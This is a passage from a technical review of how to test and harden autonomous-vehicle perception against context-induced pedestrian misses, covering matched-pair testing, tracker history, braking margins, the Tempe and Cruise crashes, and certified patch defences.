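The square root is the typical random error when the true rate is *p*, and 1.96 is the multiple that gives 95% confidence. At *p* = 0.019 the allowed error is about 0.008, and 0.019 + 0.008 = 0.027. At *p* = 0.039 the allowed error is about 0.012, and 0.039 − 0.012 = 0.027. These two values of *p* are the ends of the interval, which therefore runs from about 1.9% to 3.9%.

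This calculation assumes the frames are independent. Zhou and Sun took all their frames from a single file, so many probably showed the same cars on the same road a moment apart. If 1,000 such frames carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval around 2.7% would run from about 0.9% to 8%. The usual remedy is to use many separate recordings and treat each as a single unit when calculating the interval.

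Even if none of *n* independent pairs breaks the relation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such pairs, the tester can claim only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 pairs without a violation.

### Controls

Some detectors give different results for the same input, so the tester should first run unchanged scenes more than once. Pham and colleagues ran their detectors five times on identical data. PointPillars gave the same results each time, but the number of obstacles PointRCNN detected varied by four to seven. If a detector loses an object in 1% of repeats of unchanged scenes, and in 2.7% of scenes with a van, the van accounts for about 1.7 percentage points. Zhou and Sun do not report such a repeat for Apollo. Random variation could explain part of their 2.7%,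 but not why the rate rose to 33.5% as they added points.

New detections are as informative as lost ones. The relation covers only what the detector found in the original scene, so any disturbance will sometimes violate it, even one that adds as many detections as it removes. If the detection threshold is 0.5, a small change in score can lose a person who scored 0.51 without the van or gain one who scored 0.49. If adding the van makes the detector lose 27 people and find 26 others, it is moving borderline scores across the threshold in both directions. If the detector loses 27 and finds only 3, vans are probably making people harder to detect.

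To check whether the van's appearance matters, the tester can replace the van with a plain patch of the same size in the same place. The patch covers the same background and has similar edges, but it doesn't look like a vehicle. Suppose that in 1,000 scenes the van causes 27 losses and a grey patch causes 12, with 7 scenes failing in both tests. Then 20 scenes fail only with the van and 5 only with the patch. If the van were no worse than the patch, these 25 scenes should divide roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time, so the tester could conclude that the van's appearance contributes to the losses. If the two had caused equal numbers of losses, the cause would more likely be the pasting or the detector's sensitivity to any change.

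The tester should also state the matching tolerance before running the test and report the rate at two or three values, because a tester who chooses the tolerance afterwards can make almost any detector look good or bad. In the 2018 transplanting study, the share of affected positions varied considerably with the tolerance.

The realism check is the hardest to do well. Wang compared the distribution of edge directions in each edited image with that in its original and found that they agreed by 98% to 99%, while two unrelated photographs agreed by less than 50%. But an edited photograph differs from its original in only one small area, so it would score highly even if the new object looked absurd. Gao and colleagues asked 16 people to rank scenes made by four methods, and the participants clearly preferred MultiTest's. That is better evidence, although people can prefer the most realistic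 of four scenes without finding it realistic.

### Scenes made by generative models

Generative image models can add a van with suitable lighting and shadows without a 3D model, and they offer far more variety than a library of cut-outs. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used image generation to test six models that predict a car's speed and steering. A language model turned traffic rules from Germany and California into relations, for example that a car should slow down if a red light appears at an intersection. An image model then added the red light to a real photograph, and a video model turned the edited photograph into a short clip.

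An automatic check confirmed that the requested edit was visible in only 46% of the German cases and 50% of the Californian ones. Liang and colleagues then showed 118 pairs that had passed all their checks to 15 licensed drivers, who gave them an average realism score of 3.61 out of 5. Some drivers complained that the clips were blurred or unnaturally smooth.

In one case, the image model had removed trees to make room for pedestrians. Liang and colleagues considered this harmless because the trees did not affect how the car should drive. In a matched pair, removing a tree would spoil the result because the tree is also an unrelated object. If the detector then missed the woman, the tester could not tell whether the new van or the missing tree was the cause. To prevent this, the tester can copy only the van and its shadow from the generated image into the original, then compare this composite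 with the original by subtraction to check that no other pixels changed.

The drivers also judged whether each model's predicted speed and steering were reasonable, which gives an idea of how far such relations can be trusted. The relation's results matched the drivers' judgements in 66.2% of cases. In 14.8% the relation reported a violation that the drivers did not see, and in 19% it missed behaviour that they considered wrong. So about a third of the reported violations were false alarms, and about 39% of the cases that the drivers thought were wrong were missed. The drivers did not agree closely with one another either, partly because people disagree about how much a car should slow down in light snow. Few would dispute that a detector should still find a pedestrian when a van parks across the road, so the relation for matched pairs should cause less disagreement.

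Some useful edits change the lighting rather than add an object. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) found in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* that Apollo's camera software detected obstacles inconsistently when they changed the brightness of particular regions of a scene. A tester could brighten a patch of wall far from the woman to imitate a shop sign switching on.

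### Changing only the earlier frames

Testing the earlier-frame form requires two recordings that start differently but end identically. The tester splits a recording just after the car has passed the van, when the van is no longer in view. Before the split, one version shows the van and the other does not. After it, both versions use the same image and LiDAR files, so any difference in the output must come from the system's history or from random variation. Cui and colleagues recoloured the traffic cone that the detector might miss, whereas this test changes a different object, the van.

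The woman should first come into view at the split. If she were visible beside the van before then, the van might lower her score and leave her with a weaker record. That would be a real effect, but it would mix the same-frame form of the failure with the earlier-frame form.

Before each run, the tester clears the tracker's records and the detector's learned memory so that nothing carries over from the previous run, then plays the whole recording from the start. The part before the split has to be long enough to fill the memory, and longer than the tracker keeps the record of an object it no longer detects (two seconds at the recommended settings). As a control, the tester plays one recording twice, with a reset in between, to see how much the output varies when the history is the same.

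After the split, the system must report the same road users in both runs at the same time. The tracker may still keep a record of the van for a while. In this invented example, the system processes 10 frames per second, and the tracker creates a record after the detector finds an object in three consecutive frames.

| Frame after the split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
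| Woman detected, no van earlier | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Woman detected, van earlier | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The system has a confirmed track of her at frame 3 without the van in its history, but only at frame 10 with it. During that delay of seven frames, or 0.7 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 9.7 metres. The longest undetected run is only two frames, or 0.2 seconds, but reporting only that figure would miss most of the problem, because the scattered misses kept restarting the tracker's count. In another test, the tracker might confirm her quickly and then lose her for two seconds, and the longest undetected run would then matter more than the delay. Both figures are worth reporting for every pair and not only as averages, since an average can hide a few long delays.

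To find which part of the history caused a delay, the tester can clear only one part at the split. For example, the tester might clear the tracker's records but keep the detector's learned memory. If the delay goes away, a leftover record probably caused it. If it stays, the cause is more likely to be in the detector's memory.

Even a brief error in a road user's position history can affect where the car expects them to go. Pham and colleagues altered recorded positions in nuScenes by replacing a road user's position in a single earlier frame with the one from the frame before. Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model, then predicted paths that differed from the original ones by an average of 1.82 metres in one direction and 0.97 metres in the other. A tracker could introduce the same error if it filled a missed frame by repeating the last known position.

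### Testing the tracker by itself

A tracker works on boxes, so a tester can examine it without any images. Tracker comparisons usually give every tracker the same fixed set of detections. *Towards the evaluation of reproducible robustness in tracking-by-detection* (2015) argues that testers can see a tracker's true behaviour only by varying the detections, and it offers a toolbox that generates synthetic data to do so. In the woman's case, a tester could take the boxes from the run without the van, delete some of hers at random, and measure how long the tracker takes to confirm her. Repeating this with different miss rates, and with consecutive misses, would show how many missed detections the tracker can tolerate before she goes unrecorded for too long. The tester could then compare that limit with the misses a van causes.

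Another road user's movement can also be the only difference between two runs. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), an attacker follows a calculated path to make the tracker confuse it with a target whose behaviour doesn't change. The tests ran in the CARLA driving simulator at 10 frames per second, mainly against SORT, a common tracker. An attack counted as successful only if the tracker swapped the two identities and didn't later correct the swap.

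When two identities are swapped, both road users still have a record, but each record has the wrong past, so the swap is not a miss. The set-up would suit a test of accidents if the tester replaced the calculated paths with ordinary ones, such as a cyclist turning into a side street, and kept only the runs in which the cyclist never covered or touched the woman.

Simulators can also remove an object instantly. Han and Zhou (2020), in *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Apollo in scenes that changed so often that obstacles suddenly appeared and disappeared. Fuzz testing means feeding a program large numbers of random or odd inputs to see what breaks. The tests produced many false alarms, because even a perfect car will hit an obstacle that appears one metre in front of it. Han and Zhou used metamorphic relations to separate these cases from real faults and found a genuine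 failure rate of 3.7%. Apollo's developers confirmed some of the failures.

That rate measures how the simulated car drove, so it includes planning faults as well as perception faults. The technique is still useful for the history test because it can remove the van between one frame and the next. Real vans don't vanish like that, so a failure in such a scene would need a second test in which the van drives away normally. But sudden removal leaves the tracker and the detector's memory with the most recent possible trace of the missing van, which makes it a quick way to find recordings worth putting through the slower test.

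## Judging how dangerous a missed detection is

A violation rate gives the same weight to every road user the detector misses. Missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement for one frame counts as much as missing one in the car's lane for two seconds. To distinguish the two cases, an engineer has to work out whether the car could still have stopped.

### How long a gap the car can afford

Suppose the woman has stepped off the kerb and is standing in the car's lane. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its sensors can first pick her out at 30 metres. The system takes 0.5 seconds to detect her, plan a stop and apply the brakes, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the car stops within

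*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres,

which leaves 7 metres to spare. Now suppose a parked van makes the detector miss her for one more second. The car covers another 13.9 metres at full speed and has only 9.2 metres left for braking. It reaches her at

√(*v*² − 2*a* × 9.2) = √(192.9 − 110.4) = 9.1 metres per second,

or about 33 km/h. The same arithmetic gives the impact speed for other speeds and gaps:

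| Speed of the car | No gap | 0.5 s gap | 1 s gap | 1.5 s gap | Longest gap that still allows a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | stops | stops | stops | stops | 2.4 s |
| 40 km/h | stops | stops | stops | 20 km/h | 1.3 s |
| 50 km/h | stops | just stops | 33 km/h | 46 km/h | 0.5 s |
| 60 km/h | 15 km/h | 39 km/h | 53 km/h | 60 km/h | none |

If *D* is the distance at which she becomes detectable, the last column is *D*/*v* − *t* − *v*/(2*a*). Higher speed reduces this value because the car both reaches her sooner and takes longer to stop.

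The impact speed climbs steeply just past the limit. At 50 km/h, a detection gap of 0.5 seconds is harmless, but a gap of 0.6 seconds leads to a collision at about 14 km/h. The increase is steep because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. A car that starts braking at 50 km/h is still doing 35 km/h halfway through that distance.

In the earlier example, the departed cyclist's leftover record delayed the woman's own record by 0.17 seconds. With that delay, the car in this scenario would still stop with more than 4 metres to spare. With the 0.7-second delay from the invented pair of recordings, it would hit her at about 21 km/h.

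The result depends heavily on when the gap occurs. If the woman were detectable from 60 metres, the car could miss her for 2.7 seconds and still stop in time. A gap that ends while she is still more than 23 metres away does no harm. This is somewhat reassuring, because a detector only just recognises distant people, and an unrelated object probably affects their detection most. It doesn't help someone who comes into view at 30 metres, or a car on a slippery road. Braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it would hit that person even if the detector never missed a frame.

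### Which misses a safety metric should count

Standard pedestrian benchmarks don't measure whether the car could have stopped. The usual one uses a "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a collection of labelled street photographs. This subset includes only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) show in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that this rule can leave out a pedestrian directly in front of the car while keeping people far away on the pavement.

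They replace it with a rule based on braking. A clearly visible pedestrian belongs to the foreground if they are closer than

2 + 4 + *v*² / (2*μg*) + *vt*.

Here *μ* is the grip of the road, *g* is gravity and *t* is a processing time of 0.4 seconds. The first two terms are a 2-metre safety margin and the 4 metres between the car's rear axle and its front. For 30 km/h and a poor grip of 0.3, they round the last two terms up to 12 and 4 metres, for a total of 22 metres. A person at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in their images. At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres, so anyone using the metric has to redraw the boundary for the speeds at which the car will drive.

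They then calculate the miss rate separately for the foreground, the background and three kinds of occlusion. Each rate is an average over nine confidence thresholds, from a strict one that allows one false positive per hundred images to a loose one that allows one per image. They also separate false positives near real people from "ghost detections" on empty road, which disturb driving more.

The foreground is the right place to look for context-induced failures, because the definition requires a visible person. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 matched pairs on each of two detectors. The first loses 27 people, all in the background, and the second loses 9, all in the foreground. The second detector is much more worrying, even though its violation rate is lower.

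Distance alone still leaves out the pedestrian's path. A man 15 metres ahead who is walking away from the road counts the same as one who is about to step into it. Counting only the people already in the lane would also be unsafe, because others may walk into it before the car arrives. A woman 3 metres to the side who walks towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second reaches it in 2.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in almost exactly the same time, so if it is 30 metres away when she starts, she will be in front of it when it arrives.

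Feifel and colleagues also leave out duration, because they score single images. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* models time but uses no images. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) treat a drive as a random sequence of states, such as driving fast between intersections or slowly through one. Some states contain a hazard that requires braking. The car detects the hazard in time, detects it late or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may end in an accident, but it may also go away, for example because the car in front speeds up again. A detected hazard can still end in an accident if another vehicle cuts in too close. In their example, the car overlooks a hazard for an average of 0.8 seconds when driving fast between intersections and 2.9 seconds when driving slowly through one.

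Their hazards are mostly other vehicles, so the numbers do not apply to pedestrians, but the same calculation does. The accident rate is the rate of misses multiplied by the share of misses that end in an accident. Popov and colleagues put the accident rate of an average German driver at roughly one per 100,000 hours. In the earlier fleet illustration, each car had one context-induced miss every 500 hours. To stay within the human rate, no more than one such miss in 200 could lead to an accident, even if the car had no accidents from other causes. Nobody has measured the miss rate or the share that ends in an accident for context-induced failures.

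### From a missed object to a collision

Simulation can show how often a missed object leads to a crash. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected errors into the list of objects that perception passes to the control software, leaving the sensors unchanged. Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street with no traffic lights, through a stream of five cars that had right of way. They ran the simulation 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with one of six kinds of error.

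Hiding a car was the most dangerous of the six. It multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2 (95% interval 3.9 to 6.9), from about 1 collision for every 100 crossings without one to roughly 5.

The figure probably understates the effect of a real miss. In half of the experimental conditions, the simulator decided at random at the start of each run whether the error would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Many runs counted as having a hidden car therefore had none. Across all six kinds of error, a probability of 1% or 5% made no detectable difference to the odds of a collision, while 50% multiplied them by 8.5. Errors that lasted for a whole run multiplied the odds by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for errors that flickered on and off.

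The experiments on late information show the same kind of limit as the braking table. A perception delay of 0.29 seconds did not detectably change the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them.

Errors that hid the first car in the stream, or invented a phantom version of it, raised the odds of a crash about sixfold, while the same errors applied to the third car cut the odds to a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this difference to the particular timing of their intersection. This is a reason not to treat the 5.2 as a general constant, since the same perception error can cause a crash in one arrangement of traffic and prevent one in another. The study also involved only cars, at one intersection, with deliberately simple control software.

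*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, December 2025) simulated something closer to a short gap in detection. The vehicle ahead disappeared from the object list while the car was following it on a highway. A collision occurred in 27.3% of runs when the vehicle was missing for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the software treated it as new and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the cars came within a metre of each other in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

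The mechanism is believable because it matches what other researchers found about trackers that lose an object's history. The percentages are less trustworthy, because Ganiuly and colleagues do not name their simulator and some of their references have little to do with the claims they are attached to. The reference for their tracking method, for example, is a paper about making maps. Their results for runs without injected errors also seem inconsistent. The emergency brake was set to act when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away, and it acted in 6.1% of these runs, but the shortest time to collision they report for these runs is 1.6 seconds.

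### Why many misses never reach the brakes

However, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but could still fail to change what the car did. That study tested a complete driving system, with tracking, planning and control, whereas most attack research tests only the detector.

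A tracker can compensate for many missed detections. Suppose a system processes 10 frames per second and keeps a record for two seconds after the last detection. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 70% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in any given run of 20 frames is less than one in a thousand. Her record therefore almost always survives, and the planner still treats her as an obstacle. The car's approach also helps, because by the time it has to brake, she is larger in the image and her own pixels affect detection more relative to the van's.

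Neither point applies to someone who has just come into view, because the tracker has no record of them to keep. The 70% result is therefore a good reason not to convert a violation rate directly into a crash rate, but a weak reason to dismiss the failure. An attack that causes misses in scattered frames could have the same miss rate as a van that hides one person for one continuous second, but very different consequences.

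Evidence from actual hardware is limited. Nguyen and colleagues ran attacks on small robot cars that followed a marked track at 1 to 2 metres per second. They measured steering errors and processing delays, so their own results provide little information about pedestrians.

### When the car recognises the hazard and drives on

All of this assumes that a car will brake for a pedestrian it has detected, which may not be true of end-to-end systems. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) tested six models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Four are vision-language-action models, built from models trained on images and text, and two are world-action models, derived from video generators.

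To make matched pairs for the test, Theodoridis and colleagues took real driving scenes and rendered a walking pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the path ahead. The object appeared in every camera view and earlier frame that should show it, and only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed. They placed each object where the car, travelling at 5 to 40 km/h, would be in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The objects were easy to see, and an ordinary detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

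For each pair they compared the path the model planned with the object in view against the path it had planned without it. They then counted how much more often the first path was safe. These are the gains, in percentage points, for objects two seconds ahead in 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark:

| Model | Walking pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
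| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Physical limits on braking don't explain these results. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s², a common estimate of the maximum on a dry road, can stop for anything more than 0.7 seconds ahead at its current speed. The two Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage because they are designed for different camera inputs. On 1,045 scenes from a dataset closer to their training, Alpamayo 1.5 gained 35.7 points for standing pedestrians, but 62% of its plans in that condition were still unsafe.

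The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan, so we can see what went wrong. When a pedestrian was in the way, the text nearly always mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but the planned path did not slow enough. Both models still collided in most scenes when explicitly told to stop at once. With stationary cars, the text itself was often flawed, since Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only a third of cases and Alpamayo 2 in only a quarter.

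The inserted object here is the hazard itself, so this is not a context-induced failure, but it matters for testing for one. With an end-to-end system, a tester has to infer a miss from how the car drives, and ReactBench-AD shows that this inference is unreliable, because a car that drives at the woman may still have recognised her. A matched pair can also hide a miss caused by the van. If the model plans to drive through her with or without the van, its path hardly changes and the test records no effect. A tester should therefore confirm that the model stops for her on the empty street before adding the van.

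The weakness seems to come from training rather than from any basic limit. Normal driving data contain few emergency stops. Over ReCogDrive's successive training stages, its score on normal driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its gain for stationary cars at low speed fell from 10.4 points to 3.3. Theodoridis and colleagues then took a version from partway through training and retrained only the part that produces the path, using edited scenes with a target path that stops in time. Its gain, averaged over all objects and distances, rose from 0.5 points to 41.4, while its normal driving score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0.

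A third of the retraining scenes had the same kinds of object beside the path instead of in it, so that the model would not learn to brake for anything pasted into a picture. Retraining also improved the model's planning on real photographs of stopped vehicles, in which the researchers changed only the input for the car's own speed. The model planned a safe path in 54.2% of these, up from 6.8% before retraining.

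All of these tests scored one plan from a single moment. A real car replans several times a second and might brake in the next plan, so the figures are not collision rates.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but it never predicted her path correctly and did not slow down for her.

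NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
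| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as stationary. Once a label had lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software predicted that she would follow her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never used her successive positions to recognise that she was walking across the road.

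The car was travelling at 45 mph. Stopping from that speed takes about 42 metres within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. With the same half-second delay as in the braking example, the system needed a correct prediction about 2.6 seconds before impact, by which time it had been detecting her for three seconds.

The software also assigned a likely destination only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. It could still predict the path of a pedestrian elsewhere from their speed, but only if it continuously recognised them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one in the sequence above. The NTSB wrote, "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*).

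The system had detected that a collision was imminent by 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard if braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, not prevent it. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she had been looking down at her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators.

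The lost history resembles a context-induced failure in its effect. The sensors had a good view of her, but the software lacked the history it needed, as happens when a tracker drops a record and starts a new one. The crosswalk rule is a looser match. Her surroundings affected how the software treated her, but engineers wrote that rule for the prediction stage, whereas a detector learns its associations in training.

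The rest of the case does not fit a context-induced failure. The system reported an object at her position throughout. Its labels were wrong, which counts as a miss under the definition used here, but nothing suggests that an object elsewhere in the scene caused the error. The bicycle is the obvious candidate, but she was holding it, so it was not an unrelated object. The timeline records each change of label but not the reason for it. Finding out whether something else contributed would have required rerunning the recorded data through the same software with parts of the scene removed.

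### San Francisco, October 2023

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco resembles the case of the woman and the van even less. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after one. Her lower legs were still in view of one of the car's side cameras, and the system detected them briefly but did not go on to track a person.

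The case resembles a context-induced failure because a person was partly in view, the car had seen her moments before, and the system no longer had a record of her when it decided to move. But most of her was hidden under the car, and the other vehicle had struck her, so the case fails the condition that the unrelated object must not touch the person. It is more directly a lesson about object permanence, since a pedestrian who was in front of the car and has not been seen to leave may still be there.

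### What a crash investigation can establish

Investigators usually work from logs. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the system's data and a playback of what the sensors recorded. Such records can show that a car failed to detect someone or detected them late, but they can't by themselves show that context caused the miss, because that requires running the system again on the same scene without the unrelated object. A report that lists "failure to detect a pedestrian" as a cause therefore leaves open whether context caused the failure.

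Waymo said that an SUV had hidden the child before the Santa Monica crash of January 2026. An investigator could check this account by digitally removing the SUV from the frames recorded after the child emerged, then replaying the recording through the software. If the software then detected the child earlier, the SUV would have delayed detection even after the child came into view.

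## Making perception less dependent on context

When a matched-pair test shows that a van makes a detector miss a pedestrian, developers can change how they train the detector, limit how much of the image each detection depends on, or add another detector. In the simplified formula used earlier, the detector misses the pedestrian if the van lowers her score by more than her margin above the confidence threshold. A good remedy therefore has to reduce the van's effect without lowering the score she would get if the van were absent.

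### Training with objects out of their usual setting

Developers can weaken a detector's learned associations between objects and their usual surroundings by adding training images that show the objects elsewhere. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried this with YOLO26M, one of the five detectors in their benchmark. They trained a baseline version on 118,000 COCO photographs and other versions on the same photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones, each with a different kind of alteration. They tested all the versions on 990 photographs that they had not used to make the altered images.

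| Altered images added in training | Misses on unaltered photographs | Precision kept on new backgrounds | Precision kept after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 34.6% | 59.4% |
| Object on a new natural background | −17.7% | 38.5% | 63.5% |
| Object on blurry noise | −22.0% | 35.5% | 62.9% |
| Object moved within its photograph | −18.7% | 35.2% | 65.5% |
| Object rotated | −17.7% | 34.8% | 82.3% |
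| Object enlarged | −8.9% | 35.6% | 63.5% |

The last two columns use the benchmark's summary measure, which compares average precision on altered images with that on the originals.

Training on rotated objects recovered more than half of the precision that the baseline lost to rotation, but training on new backgrounds recovered only about 6% of the precision that the baseline lost to new backgrounds. The detector therefore remained almost as dependent on context as before.

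The gains on unaltered photographs are larger but hard to interpret. The retrained versions produced 22% to 36% more boxes per image, and Zlotnikov and colleagues do not report how many of the extra boxes were false positives. Lowering the baseline's confidence threshold would also have produced more boxes and fewer misses. Average precision rose too, from 0.877 to as much as 0.904. But average precision and the number of misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every version, so they appear to be the same measurement expressed in two ways.

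The researchers also report that training on new backgrounds improved robustness to the other kinds of alteration by 11.3 percentage points. However, they included the difficult new-background test only in the baseline's average. If both averages cover the same four tests, the gain is about 0.8 points.

Training each version this way took only about a day on one graphics processor, and the finished detector runs as fast as before. But none of the altered images added an unrelated object to a street, so the experiment does not show whether such training would help the detector find the woman when the van is there.

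### Retraining on failed pairs

Developers could address that case by retraining the detector on matched pairs it has failed. They would add the image with the van to the training data, with a correct box around the woman. The gains from retraining on MultiTest's scenes do not show how well retraining on matched pairs would work, because those scenes mixed context effects with ordinary occlusion.

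If every van added to the training data has a pedestrian nearby, the detector may learn to report a pedestrian near any van. The data should therefore also include the same vans beside empty kerbs. The ReactBench-AD retraining scenes similarly included objects both in the path and beside it.

The detector may also learn to recognise signs of editing. To check for this, developers can keep some streets, objects and editing methods out of the training data. With 50 street objects, for example, they could train on 40 and test on the other 10 with a different rendering tool. If violations fall only for the 40 familiar objects, the detector has learned about those objects but has not become less dependent on context in general.

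### Limiting how far context reaches

Changing the network's design can stop distant pixels from affecting a detection at all. Saha and colleagues restricted the later layers of YOLOv2 to 1×1 windows, which made it immune to their corner pattern but lowered its average precision on clean images from 76 to about 60.

A formula in Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, shows why narrow receptive fields help. Let *p* be the width of the changed part of the image, *r* the width of the receptive field, and *s* the distance between neighbouring feature positions, all in pixels. Along one direction, the change can affect at most

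⌈(*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*⌉

positions, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the van is 180 pixels wide and the positions are 8 pixels apart. With a receptive field of 321 pixels, the van can affect 63 positions across the image. With one of 33 pixels, it can affect 27. If the woman is 100 pixels from the van, the features centred on her are then exactly the same with or without it, because they depend on only 16 pixels to either side.

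Making perception less dependent on context lowers its accuracy. Xiang and Mittal note that the best provably robust image classifier of the time, which used small receptive fields, lost more than 20% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark. In pedestrian detection, accuracy would probably drop most for people who are distant or half hidden, since context helps most in detecting them.

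A restricted detector can therefore do better in matched-pair tests while finding fewer people. Suppose the standard detector gives a distant woman a score of 0.62, and the van lowers this to 0.47, below the detection threshold of 0.5. A restricted detector might score her at 0.45 with or without the van. It would miss her in both scenes, so the pair would not count as a violation. Developers should check how many small and partly hidden people a restricted detector misses, as well as its violation rate.

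A less drastic option is to keep the wide receptive field but penalise the detector during training when pixels outside a person's bounding box strongly affect that person's detection score. This could preserve some useful context but would not guarantee that a distant object has no effect.

### DetectorGuard

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change of a specified kind can defeat it for particular objects. DetectorGuard combines an ordinary detector with a network that has small receptive fields, so the system does not have to rely on the less accurate network for its boxes. It processes an image in three steps:

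1. The ordinary detector produces its usual list of boxes.
2. The second network estimates, for each part of the image, whether any object is there. It limits the influence of individual features, for example by capping large values or taking a majority vote, so that a few corrupted features cannot determine the result.
3. The system compares the two outputs. If the second network finds an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alert. If the detector has a box that the second network does not support, the system keeps the box.

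The last rule keeps the second network's misses from reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Overall, accuracy on these images falls by less than 1%. But any object the second network misses is unprotected. Xiang and Mittal tuned this network so that most of its errors would be misses, because false detections would cause false alerts.

For a certified object, the proof guarantees that the system will either detect part of it or raise an alert, whatever the attacker puts in the patch. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, but it covers only one patch of limited size. The patch can be on the object, near it or far from it. The case where it is far away is the most similar to the van across the road.

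*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) reports that DetectorGuard can certify about 30% of objects in VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and about 10% in COCO, against a patch that is far from the object and covers 1% of the image. An uncertified object may still survive every attack, but this is not proven. Even for a certified pedestrian, the system may only raise an alert without giving a position, so the car would need a safe way to respond.

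### ObjectSeeker

ObjectSeeker tries to remove the patch by blacking out parts of the image. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. If a line passes between the van and the woman, one of these runs blacks out the van and applies the detector to the woman's side of the image.

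ObjectSeeker then discards any box from the masked images that duplicates one from the full image, and merges the rest. If several masked images give a box for the woman but the full image doesn't, the output contains one merged box for her.

The proof works because the patch cannot affect a masked image in which it is completely hidden, so if the detector finds the woman in that image, it will find her whatever the patch looks like. The certification procedure checks this for every allowed patch position, and the proof also covers the step that combines the boxes. ObjectSeeker doesn't need to know the patch's size when it runs, but the proof holds only for a size and a set of positions specified in advance.

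The guarantee requires a box of the right class that covers more than a chosen share of the object's true box. A box around the woman's upper half, for example, covers 50% of hers. The guarantee does not require a tight fit, so a much larger pedestrian box that takes in both her and an empty stretch of kerb would count. Such a box would be enough to warn the planner, but it would give a poor estimate of her position.

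| | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for a certified object | Part of the object detected, or an alert | A box of the right class covering enough of the object |
| Change covered by the proof | One patch of a specified size, with any content | One patch of a specified size, with any content |
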